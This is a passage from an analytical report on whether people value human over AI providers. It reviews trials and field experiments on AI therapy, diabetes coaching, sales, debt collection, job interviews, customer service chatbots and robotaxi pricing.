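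The label may still have had an effect that the trial was too small to detect. In laboratory experiments with healthy volunteers, the label changed ratings of empathy by about a third of a standard deviation. A change of that size in social anxiety would be 3.8 points, just inside the confidence interval. Participants falsely told that a human was writing to them also only partly believed it. On average, they put the chance at just under 50 out of 100, compared with 27 among those told it was an AI. People who use a therapy app know for certain that they are dealing with a machine, and might react more strongly.

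Patients' beliefs about their treatment for social anxiety can strongly affect how they respond to it. Hlynsson and colleagues cite an earlier trial of the drug escitalopram, in which patients who thought they were taking an "active placebo" responded less than a third as often as patients who knew what the drug was. Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that the content of written feedback may be more noticeable than its source, but they did not test this.

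A bigger problem is that feedback from anyone may have made little difference. Participants who took the course without feedback finished with an average score of 24.4, compared with 26.2 for the four feedback groups combined. The course clearly worked, since people who took it ended up 13.6 points below those on the waiting list. If the feedback added nothing to the course, an AI could match the therapists without being any good at therapy. Only 20 of the 44 people in the group without feedback completed the final questionnaire, so the trial can't rule out that feedback helps. An earlier meta-analysis that the paper cites found that human guidance in online treatment was slightly better than automated guidance at reducing symptoms and keeping people in treatment.

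Therapists also had a small role in this treatment. Those who give this kind of feedback spend about 20 minutes a week on each patient, or three hours over nine weeks, and the patient never sees or hears them. The result is therefore good evidence about one task in therapy, commenting on homework, but weak evidence about face-to-face sessions.

Most participants had expected the AI to do worse. Before group assignment, 349 applicants rated how credible the treatment would be with feedback from a human and with feedback from an AI. 74% rated the human version higher and 14% the AI version. But only 49% of the 263 participants said they would prefer a human if they could choose, while 37% had no preference and 13% preferred the AI. Evidently some people thought a human would give better feedback but did not mind much who gave it. For homework feedback, many patients probably underestimate *b*,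 and information about results might persuade some of them to choose the AI, though those with a large human premium would still prefer a therapist.

According to Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), a few participants replied to the AI's messages that nobody had ever understood them so well and that their therapist had chosen the right profession. After the trial, the researchers offered to tell all participants whether a human or an AI had written to them, and only about one in five wanted to know. The others may not have cared, or may have preferred not to learn that their sympathetic therapist was an AI.

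Carlbring has received fees from OpenAI within the past three years, though the trial had no outside funding. He told Stockholm University that the next step is to find out whether psychologists can help more patients by reviewing and approving AI drafts. He does not present the result as a reason to replace therapists.

### Therapy chatbots on their own

Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, held the whole conversation itself. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested it in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), which recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 people Therabot for eight weeks, with daily reminders for the first four, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that symptoms fell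 by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, while concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at high risk of an eating disorder. All three groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list.

Ninety-five percent of people with access to Therabot talked to it, and on average they sent 260 messages and spent a little over six hours with it during the first four weeks. They often started conversations themselves, including in the middle of the night. They rated their alliance with it at 3.59 on a standard questionnaire, a score the researchers describe as comparable to those in outpatient therapy. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, suspects that people felt comfortable partly because a bot would not judge them, which fits what Shi and colleagues' participants said about AI listeners.

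The waiting list makes the comparison with human therapists indirect. Some people with depression get better without treatment, and researchers can use the waiting list to subtract that improvement, but not to measure how much the same people would have improved with a therapist. When Jacobson says the results are comparable to those of good outpatient therapy, he is comparing Therabot's users with patients in other studies. Those patients had not answered a social media advertisement and may have been more or less ill. The trial shows that Therabot is better than waiting, but not whether *b* is positive or negative.

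Therabot, too, had staff on call. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate responses 13 times. Heinz, one of the researchers who tested the chatbot, told Dartmouth that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

A larger trial compared a chatbot directly with human-led treatment. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a conversational AI, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. On a scale from 0 to 21, anxiety fell 2.17 points more with the AI than with group therapy. Well-being also improved more with the AI, but symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

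The AI's advantage over the waiting list was 2.15 points, almost the same as its advantage over group therapy, so group therapy did no more for anxiety than waiting did. Its well-being results were about 3.4 points better than the waiting list's, but it was a weak comparison for anxiety treatment. Students in group therapy also share a therapist, while each student can use the AI individually at any hour. The trial is good evidence that an AI can do better than a human-led service a university might offer, but it provides little evidence about how AI compares with individual therapy.

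Pooled results are more modest. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI for mental health. Depression fell by 0.21 standard deviations more with generative AI than in the comparison groups, a small effect. A stricter calculation widened the confidence interval to include zero, and the improvement in anxiety was not statistically significant. The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias, and few followed people for longer than three months.

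It is also unclear whether a chatbot needs special training in therapy. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared ordinary ChatGPT with ChatMind, an app that guides users through solution-focused therapy, a short treatment in which the client works out small, practical steps towards a goal. The 147 participants were not in psychiatric treatment. Over three weeks, 44 were supposed to complete nine sessions with ChatMind and 60 to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, while 43 did neither.

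Both chatbots reduced depression on one questionnaire by a little under half a standard deviation compared with no treatment. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. ChatMind was not significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure, and the difference on the first depression questionnaire was 0.19 points out of 27. The trial had so few participants that it could have missed a modest advantage for either chatbot.

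A larger share of people finished with ChatGPT (38 of 60) than with ChatMind (17 of 44). This may be due more to session length than to the product, because some ChatMind sessions lasted about half an hour while ten minutes was enough with ChatGPT. The researchers tracked ChatMind sessions through the app but relied on ChatGPT users to report their own, so they may have missed more lapses in the ChatGPT group. Still, people don't seem to need a therapy product to keep talking to a chatbot about their problems. If a general chatbot they already have works just as well, a specialised one adds nothing to *b*.

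Few trials compare AI directly with therapists. The review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* found ten studies of language models in therapy-like roles, and only four followed people over time. The AI in these trials also becomes outdated quickly. Kuta and colleagues' participants used GPT-4o, and a trial of current models might have a better result.

### How clinicians and clients rate a session

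Experts can also compare quality by judging the sessions. Limbic, a company that makes AI for mental health care, ran such a study, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*). In the study, 227 people each had a live, unscripted session with a licensed CBT therapist, a standard language model such as GPT-4 or Claude, or the same kind of model with Limbic's added software, which is meant to supply clinical reasoning. Twenty-two expert clinicians then read anonymous transcripts without knowing who had conducted the session, and scored each one on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of how competently a therapist delivers CBT.

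The models with Limbic's software scored higher than the human therapists, and 43% higher on average than the standard models. According to the company, 74.3% of AI sessions scored above the cutoff for the top 10% of human sessions. But the ratings that people who took part in the sessions gave the AI and the human therapists did not differ significantly.

The clinicians looked for good technique, such as a clear structure and well-chosen questions, which clients may not notice or value much. If clients choose a provider based on their own experience, the AI's better technique matters little to them unless it also helps them recover. The trial did not test whether it does, because each person had a single session. The company also calls the trial double-blind, which implies that participants did not know whether their partner was human. If so, their equal ratings don't show whether clients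 would rate a therapist lower if they knew it was an AI.

Limbic also analysed 19,674 conversations from people who used its app outside the trial. Of the users with the most exposure to the added software, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. This is weak evidence that the software caused the recovery, since people who are motivated or already improving may do more of the structured exercises that activate it. Some users were also seeing a human therapist in Britain's National Health Service.

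Limbic has an obvious interest in these results. Blind rating by outside clinicians makes it hard to favour one side when scoring, but Limbic still chose the scale and the comparison. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026), an independent report, describes a study in which chatbots managed basic therapeutic conversations but struggled to apply specific techniques consistently. This is roughly the weakness in standard models that Limbic says its software corrects.

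### An app in place of a diabetes coach

The clearest evidence on whether people start and finish an AI-led programme comes from diabetes prevention. People with prediabetes have blood sugar that is higher than normal but not high enough for diabetes, and they can lower their risk by losing weight and exercising. In the United States, lifestyle coaches teach them how in a year-long programme, much as nurses educate patients. Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, randomly referred 368 adults with prediabetes to either a remote programme led by human coaches or a fully automated one led by AI.

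The automated programme consisted of an app called Sweetch and a connected bathroom scale. The app tracked weight and activity, and an algorithm adapted its notifications to each user's behaviour. Participants succeeded if they kept their blood sugar below the diabetic range and met a target for weight loss, weight loss combined with exercise, or lower blood sugar.

| | AI-led programme | Human-led programme |
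|---|---|---|
| Started | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Succeeded after 12 months | 31.7% | 31.9% |

Mathioudakis and colleagues established that the AI programme was noninferior to the human one, but with a generous margin of 15 percentage points. With that margin, an AI programme with a true success rate of 17% could have passed as no worse than a human one with 32%, despite helping only about half as many people. The trial's results, however, make a shortfall of more than 8.2 points unlikely.

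The rates of starting and completing measure how people chose to spend their own time. The trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024), specifies an open-label design, so participants knew whether their coach was an AI or a human. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025), the researchers did not encourage anyone to take part after the referral. If these patients had strongly disliked AI coaching, fewer of them should have started, not more.

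However, each participant could only accept or decline one programme, so the trial does not show that they preferred an AI to a human. The most likely reason for the higher numbers is convenience. The human-led programme began with 16 weekly sessions at set times, while the app came in the post with its scale and could be used at any time. Someone who prefers human coaches might still use the app more because it requires no scheduling.

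Among people who started, completion was also higher in the AI-led programme, at 68% against 61% in the human-led one. Yet the higher participation did not lead to more success. The app may have done less for each person who used it, or it may have attracted less committed people, who would never have started a programme with weekly meetings and who gained little from the app.

Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, studied 151 people from the AI group. The typical user opened the app on 98 of 330 days, and less often as the year went on. The heaviest users had a median age of 65, compared with 52 among the lightest users. This contradicts the idea that older patients avoid automated care, and fits the polls in which older Americans were more hopeful about medical AI.

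The benefit may have come from the scale rather than the AI. When Lalani and colleagues asked people which features had helped them reach their goals, 50% named the scale and 29% named the notifications, the feature that relied most on AI and came closest to replacing a coach. Stepping on a scale that records the result may provide much of the benefit of a weekly meeting. If so, this is evidence that a cheap device can replace some coaching, but weaker evidence about whether patients accept an AI in the coach's role.

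The trial's measures of success also did not include diabetes itself. ConscienHealth's *Can AI Replace Human Coaches for Diabetes Prevention?* (2025) reports the accompanying editorial's caution that weight and blood sugar are only proxies for the disease. The human-led programmes had also moved online because of the pandemic, which may have made them less appealing than in-person meetings. The National Institutes of Health, a US government agency, funded the trial. The company behind Sweetch was paid for its service but did not analyse the data.

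### Who agrees to take part

Everyone in these trials had agreed to accept an AI, or at least the chance of one. Hlynsson and colleagues mentioned AI when they recruited, and they acknowledge that this may have attracted people who were more willing to use it. Half of their participants would still have preferred a human, but anyone who refuses AI categorically would not have signed up. The trial therefore could not measure how many people with social anxiety would refuse it.

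Refusals can make an AI service less useful than a trial suggests. Suppose a clinic offers AI feedback to 100 patients, and 40 refuse it, go without treatment and don't improve. If the other 60 improve by 12 points each, the average improvement across all 100 is 7.2 points. If all 100 would accept equally effective feedback from a human therapist, the average would be 12. A trial that recruited only from the 60 would correctly show that the two treatments work equally well, but the clinic would help 40 fewer people by switching to AI.

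Volunteers can be unusual in other ways. Kuta and colleagues recruited some of theirs through a wellness app owned by ChatMind's parent company, so these people already used their phones to look after their mental health. Lalani and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of eligible Americans join any diabetes prevention programme, whereas the diabetes trial's 368 volunteers were willing to spend a year on one.

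Researchers could measure refusal if, before asking anyone to join a study, they randomly varied whether a clinic offered patients an AI or a human and counted how many said no. The diabetes trial came closest to this, because people were free to ignore their referral. Of the 183 people referred to the AI, 12 never started, compared with 32 of the 185 referred to a human coach. But all of them had agreed to be assigned to either one before they knew which they would get.

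## Experiments and company experience with phone and chat agents

Companies can randomly assign customers to a human or an AI caller without asking for volunteers, so experiments on phone calls also include people who would never have joined a trial of AI. The people called have real money or a job at stake. However, most of these experiments measure success for the company, such as a sale or a repaid debt, which customers may not have wanted.

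### Sales calls and disclosure

The best-known experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), predates today's language models. A financial services company made highly structured sales calls offering loan renewals to more than 6,200 customers, using either a chatbot or a human worker for each call. Some customers never learned that the caller was a bot, while others learned it at the start of the call or later (INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*).

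Bots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, so it sold less than inexperienced workers did. Customers were curt with the disclosed bot and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic, although it was just as competent.

This is a large label effect with real money at stake, but it may not all be a human premium. The calls were unsolicited, and some people find it awkward to refuse a friendly person but not a machine. If that is why they bought less from the disclosed bot, the human callers were better at applying pressure, which customers would not pay extra for.

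Disclosure did less harm when it came late in the call or when the customer had used AI before, so the effect might shrink as AI becomes familiar. It also seems to depend on what the call offers. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had a voice chatbot call 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Disclosure reduced the drivers' response rate by only about 11%. A driver who wants work has a reason to listen to a dispatcher, human or AI, whereas a borrower may not want another loan.

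Companies also have less freedom to hide their bots than they did in 2019. California has a bot disclosure law, and since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required transparency from AI systems that deal with people. The practical comparison is now between a disclosed AI and a human.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared human sales staff with an AI sales agent on 20 websites that sold furniture, beauty products, hotel stays and holiday rentals. Between May and September 2026, the sites randomly showed visitors a chat window staffed either by their usual sales staff or by Javo, an agent that introduced itself as an AI. Of the visitors who chatted with the AI, 11.26% bought or booked, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 5% fewer sales with the AI to 6% more. Customers rated their satisfaction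 at 4.42 out of 5 with the AI and 4.43 with the staff. A conversation cost the company $0.06 with the AI and $3.40 with a person.

The quality of the AI mattered more than whether the seller was human. On a larger set of 100 websites, chats with Javo led to a sale 21.6% more often than chats in an identical window with GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model. Tannenbaum had trained Javo on 4.6 million commercial conversations. If the same gap held on the 20 staffed sites, GPT-5.2 would have sold less than the human staff did.

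These results need independent confirmation, because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and did not register the study in advance. Visitors who dislike AI could also ignore the chat window, so those who talked to the AI may have minded it less than average. The experiment did not test an undisclosed AI, so it cannot show whether the label still reduces sales. A disclosed AI might match human staff because visitors don't mind the label, or because it sells better than humans do and this offsets the sales lost to the label.

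### Job applicants who could choose their interviewer

Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran the largest experiment with a modern voice agent, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent identified itself as an AI at the start of the call. Applicants knew that human recruiters would make all the hiring decisions afterwards.

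Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer. The share was 82% among people who had applied online and 69% among those who had walked into a recruitment office. Even among survey respondents who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% chose the AI interviewer.

Speed may explain much of this. The AI could interview people at any hour, including immediately after the invitation. Among online applicants who eventually started a job, the median time from application to interview was about 8 hours with the AI and 12 with a human. The way the company offered the choice may also have helped the AI. When applicants did not respond to the invitation, the AI agent called them, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they preferred. The 69% among walk-in applicants is more impressive because human recruiters asked them in person. Chicago Booth's *Does AI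 Beat Humans at Recruiting?* adds that applicants may have expected an AI to be fairer or more consistent.

Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received job offers, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by humans, a relative increase of 12%. They were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month. Most of the company's recruiters (61%) had predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive than those hired after human interviews.

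One reason for the higher offer rate is that the AI covered more of the required topics, an average of 6.8 compared with 5.5 for human interviewers. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, but were about as likely to recommend the company. In the AI group, 3.3% reported gender discrimination by the interviewer, compared with 6.0% in the human group. Only 14% of applicants who received the survey completed it.

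The experiment also gives a rare measure of how often people refuse to talk to an AI when something real is at stake. In about 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant ended the conversation for this reason. Some of them may have hoped that a human would call instead, so the 5% may include people who would have talked to an AI if they had no other option. Technical failures affected another 7% of the interviews.

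Unlike ordinary customers, who want a pleasant and useful conversation, job applicants want to be hired and will choose whichever interviewer seems more likely to lead to an offer. Those who chose the AI scored lower on a language test (3.14 out of 6, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human). Weaker candidates may have expected to do better with an AI, or feared a human's reaction to their English.

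An applicant's choice of interviewer can influence the hiring decision. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi in which employers treat that choice as information about the applicant's ability. If an employer notices that strong candidates tend to choose humans, an applicant who would rather talk to the AI might ask for a human to look confident, so the choice would not reveal the applicant's human premium.

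Applicants may also accept an AI interviewer more readily than an AI that decides whom to hire. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between hypothetical systems for screening applications. They valued human involvement about as much as a cut in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Jabarian and Henkel's applicants did not have to choose between human involvement and accuracy, because a human would judge them whether a person or an AI interviewed them.

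### Debt collection

In one large experiment, humans were much better than AI at persuading people to repay overdue debts. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese consumer lender that took a random sample of newly overdue debts each month. Humans called half of these borrowers from the start, while an AI called the other half until humans took over on day 6.

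By day 5, the human callers had collected 12 yuan more than the AI for every 100 yuan overdue. The gap shrank to 2 yuan by day 10, after humans had taken over the AI's cases, and to 0.8 yuan by day 30. It then hardly changed for the rest of the year. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments. By contrast, the shortfall after a call from an inexperienced human collector disappeared within days.

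The company left most debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to the AI permanently and gave larger ones to humans by day 6. Choi and colleagues also compared debts just below and just above this limit, which should otherwise be very similar. The AI's shortfall reached 9 yuan per 100 after about a month and was still around 5 yuan after a year.

Borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI than on a human caller. But on the first call they answered, they were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI that they would pay, and they kept fewer of the promises they made to it. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less ashamed of breaking it.

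This does not show that borrowers prefer humans, since some might much prefer calls from an AI because it is easier to ignore. Even after subtracting their pay, the human callers were more cost-effective for the lender than the AI, except on small debts. A company may therefore keep human staff for a job that customers would be happy to have an AI do. The same sense of obligation could also help a client, for example one who has promised a therapist to leave the house every day.

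The technology was also old. The AI received five upgrades during the study, the most important between August and October 2021, years before Jabarian and Henkel's voice agent. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports the opposite result from two field experiments with a loan collection company, where AI callers collected 49% to 94% more than human workers when the emotion they displayed suited the situation. Those borrowers did not know that the caller was an AI. The results could differ because borrowers respond to a convincing voice but feel less obliged to pay once they recognise a machine, or because the companies and their software were different.

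### Chatbots in front of a human queue

In customer service, callers want something and usually choose between trying a bot now and waiting for a person. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, call such a bot a gatekeeper because it handles the requests it can and passes the rest to a human. They tested how people choose in experiments where participants actually had to wait.

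A simplified version of their task uses stages of 20 seconds each. A participant who chooses the live agent waits in line for 20 seconds and then gets 20 seconds of service, so the total is always 40 seconds. A participant who chooses the chatbot starts at once and spends 20 seconds with it. If the bot fails, the participant still has to wait 20 seconds in line and spend 20 seconds with the live agent. If *p* is the probability that the bot succeeds, the expected time in seconds is

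20 + (1 − *p*) × 40.

| Bot's success rate | Expected time, bot first | Time with the live agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 50% | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 75% | 30 seconds | 40 seconds |

Trying the bot first saves time on average if its success rate is higher than the time it takes divided by the time needed to get help from a human, including the queue. For example, if the bot takes half as long as getting help from a human, it has to succeed more than half the time to save time.

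Participants made 33 choices of this kind, with different success rates and waiting times, and then had to sit through three of them before they were paid. They chose the bot more often when it was quicker or more reliable. But even when the bot would have saved time on average, between 10% and 70% of participants didn't choose it.

To find out why, Kagan and colleagues removed the words "chatbot" and "live agent" for some participants, who saw only two unnamed ways of waiting. These participants also avoided the option that might require a second stage. Other participants chose between two unnamed options with no uncertainty, one that always had two stages of service and one that always had a single stage. Someone who cared only about time would have picked the two-stage option in about 5.5 of every 11 choices, but participants picked it in 4.5. This is roughly what we would expect if they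 were willing to lose 2 seconds out of 40 to avoid a transfer. Not knowing whether they would be transferred put people off further.

Adding the labels back made no significant difference when the stages lasted about 20 seconds. When the stages were twice as long, the labels reduced the bot's share by up to about 10 percentage points. So people were reluctant mostly because of the process, though they also showed some dislike of the bot itself when the stages were longer.

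Two preliminary tests had people choose between an AI and a human agent that performed equally well. In the first, 113 people tried a chatbot and a live agent that each took 20 seconds, and 56 chose the live agent for a longer interaction. In the second, both agents had a 50% chance of failing and passing the person on, and 49 of 100 people chose the live agent. The human premium was close to zero in both tests, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest preference for either the human or the AI.

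However, the "live agent" in most of these experiments was a set of prompts on a screen, and participants had no real problem to solve. When research assistants played the live agent in a real-time chat, participants avoided the chatbot slightly more. A caller with a disputed bill might value talking to a person more than a participant in an online study does.

Showing people the average total time for both options also raised the share who chose the bot, by up to 20 percentage points when the stages were long. With short stages, people chose the bot more often if it reported that it could not solve a problem than if it always offered a solution, right or wrong. A company can also reduce the time lost when the bot fails by letting those customers skip the queue. In the example above, the bot route would then take at most 40 seconds, so people would never lose time by trying the bot.

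### Dislike of AI and dislike of unsolved problems

Real chatbots have often been bad enough to justify avoiding them. Kagan and colleagues asked 400 people about a recent customer service experience. Chatbots had solved the problem in 34% to 42% of cases, and live agents in 79% to 87%. Average satisfaction was 2.2 out of 5 for chatbots and 3.1 for live agents. But more than three-quarters of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with at most a third of live-agent users.

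The bot succeeds 38% of the time, so trying it first saves time on average only if it takes less than 38% as long as getting help from a human. If a human takes 15 minutes in total, the bot has to take less than 5.7 minutes. Customers who skip the bot may have no objection to AI, and would also skip a human receptionist who solved a third of problems and sent everyone else back to the queue.

A caller who insisted on a person over a quick bot that solved nine problems in ten, like the one in the Parloa poll, would be showing either a human premium or a strong dislike of transfers. A company could find out which by offering such callers a human who also solves nine in ten and transfers the rest. Callers who accept have a human premium, while those who insist on an agent who never transfers anyone mainly dislike being transferred.

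Some customers also dislike service bots because they see them as a way for the company to save money at the customer's expense, as Castelo and colleagues (2023) found in experiments cited by Kagan and colleagues. Better answers alone might not remove this resentment, but a lower price for customers who use the AI could, because it would give them a share of the savings. It would also raise *s* in the choice rule.

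### Companies that replaced their agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents. It also said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, came back with the same problem 25% less often, and finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

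In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept its AI assistant but began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always reach a person. Many commentators took this as proof that AI customer service had failed. In November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the change, and had saved $60 million.

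Klarna's figures can be consistent with both the early success and the later regret. If a bot takes 2 minutes and a human takes 11, trying the bot first saves time on average whenever it solves more than 18% of problems, as long as customers can easily reach a human afterwards. So most customers could be better off while a minority with difficult problems became much worse off. An average satisfaction score can hide that minority, and comparing averages favors the AI if human agents get the hardest cases. All these figures come from Klarna, which had an interest in presenting itself to investors as a leader in AI.

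Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more completely. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The workers' union said calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted the jobs were still needed and let the workers stay.

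Klarna complained about quality, and the bank had misjudged how much work remained. Neither company reported that customers had rejected an AI that solved their problems, so these cases provide evidence about *b*, the AI's quality, but little evidence about the human premium. They also show that a company's decision to replace its staff is weak evidence that customers accept AI, because managers can base that decision on a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

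### Rights to reach a human

Most Americans in the Johns Hopkins survey wanted guaranteed access to a person, and some governments have begun to require it. In December 2025, Spain passed a customer service law that covers large companies and providers of essential services such as energy and telecoms. The law bars them from relying on automated systems alone and entitles customers to speak to a person on request. It also sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes and gives companies a year to adapt.

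European Union rules that took effect in June 2026 cover financial services sold at a distance, such as online loans. If a company uses a chatbot or similar tool to explain a contract, the customer can ask for a human before signing. In the United States, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. Their bill would require companies to disclose when they use AI in customer service and to transfer callers to a person in the United States on request.

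A right to speak to a human is of little use to someone with a simple question if they have to spend 40 minutes on hold, and a company could discourage people from using it by understaffing the human line. Spain's three-minute waiting target limits this. Quick, reliable access to a human could also make people more willing to try the AI, because a failed attempt would waste less of their time. Kagan and colleagues found that people chose the bot more often when the wait after a failure was shorter.

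Such laws could also produce better evidence than polls do. If a human is available within three minutes at no charge, companies can count how many callers ask for one immediately and how many ask only after the AI has failed. Callers who ask only after a failure mainly want their problem solved. Those who ask immediately may prefer a human even to an equally good AI, or may remember an older, worse bot. A company could tell which by checking whether they still ask for a human after the AI has solved several of their problems.

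## Robotaxi fares, ridership and safety

San Francisco comes close to a direct test of whether customers choose a human or a machine. For most trips within the city, people can order a Waymo in one app or a car with a driver in another, and they pay for either with their own money.

### What the rides cost

Between 25 March and 25 April 2025, Obi collected nearly 90,000 price offers from Waymo, Uber and Lyft in San Francisco and compared prices for the same routes at the same times. CleanTechnica reports average fares of $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft, so Waymo cost 31% more than Uber and 41% more than Lyft. At peak hours, Waymo cost about $9.50 more than Uber and $11 more than Lyft, according to Molla in *As the race for autonomy heats up*.

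The premium had shrunk by the following winter. Obi found that Waymo's average fare was about 13% above Uber's and 27% above Lyft's, and the median Waymo ride cost $2.31 more than the median Uber. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports that this second sample contained nearly 95,000 rides between late November 2025 and 1 January 2026. The sample also covered the South Bay, so the two periods are not perfectly comparable. Some of the excitement about driverless rides may have worn off. Waymo also had more cars to fill, and it may have had to charge less to attract people beyond its keenest customers.

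Tesla charged an average of $1.99 per kilometre that winter, less than half of what the other three charged. But its cars still carried a human safety driver, and Axios thinks Tesla was probably subsidising the rides. People who chose them may simply have wanted a cheap trip. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) reported in August that a ride with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, could cost more than an Uber.

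All of Obi's figures are quoted fares, not completed purchases, so the average gap between Waymo's and Uber's quotes can differ a lot from the gap riders pay. Suppose Waymo quotes $18 at noon and $30 at six o'clock, while Uber quotes $16 and $20. The average gap between the quotes is $6, but if riders take Waymo only at noon and switch to Uber in the evening, they pay only $2 more for Waymo.

### What paying $4.85 more reveals

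At the spring 2025 averages, a Waymo cost $4.85 more than an Uber. Someone who compares the two and picks Waymo must therefore value its ride at least $4.85 more than Uber's, counting every difference between them except price. In the choice rule, the price saving *s* is −4.85, so *b* − *h* must be at least $4.85.

We can't tell from the choice how much of that value comes from quality and how much from the absence of a driver. Suppose one rider would pay $6 for Waymo's smoother ride and $1 for a human driver, so *b* = 6 and *h* = 1. Another rider sees no difference in quality but would pay $5 to be alone in the car, so *b* = 0 and *h* = −5. Both have *b* − *h* = 5, and both choose Waymo. If Uber's drivers became just as smooth, the first rider would switch to Uber and the second would stay with Waymo.

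The car itself accounts for some of the difference. Obi compared Waymo, whose cars were mostly Jaguars, with UberX and Lyft's standard service, whose drivers use ordinary cars. Some riders might have paid $4.85 extra for a Jaguar with a driver.

Tips narrow the price gap. A rider who would have tipped an Uber driver $3 pays only $1.85 more in total for the Waymo. But Waymo riders also wait longer, 15 to 20 minutes compared with about 6 for an Uber or Lyft, according to Asplund's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, an analysis for the investor research site Sacra. If the same rider would pay $2 to avoid the extra wait, everything else about the Waymo has to be worth at least $3.85 more to them than the Uber for them to choose it.

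The inference also fails for people who never compared prices. A tourist may order a Waymo for the experience without opening Uber's app. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) reports that for visitors to San Francisco, the first Waymo ride is often the most memorable part of the trip.

### Why riders choose a car without a driver

Most Waymo riders seem to prefer it to the alternatives. In a 2025 Obi survey of more than 500 riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, over 70% preferred Waymo to its competitors, according to heise online's *Waymo robotaxis are more expensive and arrive later than the competition*. Almost half of the men, and slightly fewer of the women, would trust it with their children. However, heise online describes the respondents as Waymo customers, and people who dislike driverless cars are unlikely to become customers.

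Some of the advantages of driverless taxis come from how ride-hailing companies manage their drivers. Asplund points out that an Uber or Lyft driver can cancel, miss the pickup, take a wrong turn or expect a tip. A company could fix much of this without removing the driver, for example by banning tips and penalizing cancellations, so these advantages belong in *b*. Not having to tip was the most popular advantage of driverless taxis in YouGov's American poll, so Waymo may appeal to some people who don't object to a human driver.

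Small talk is harder to classify. A silent driver would satisfy someone who only wants quiet, but not someone who feels watched or feels rude for not talking. Molla quotes Obi's chief revenue officer, who sees a "real preference to sometimes be in the car without a driver". A rider might pay to be alone after a long day at work and be happy to chat on the way to a party, so *h* can change from one trip to the next.

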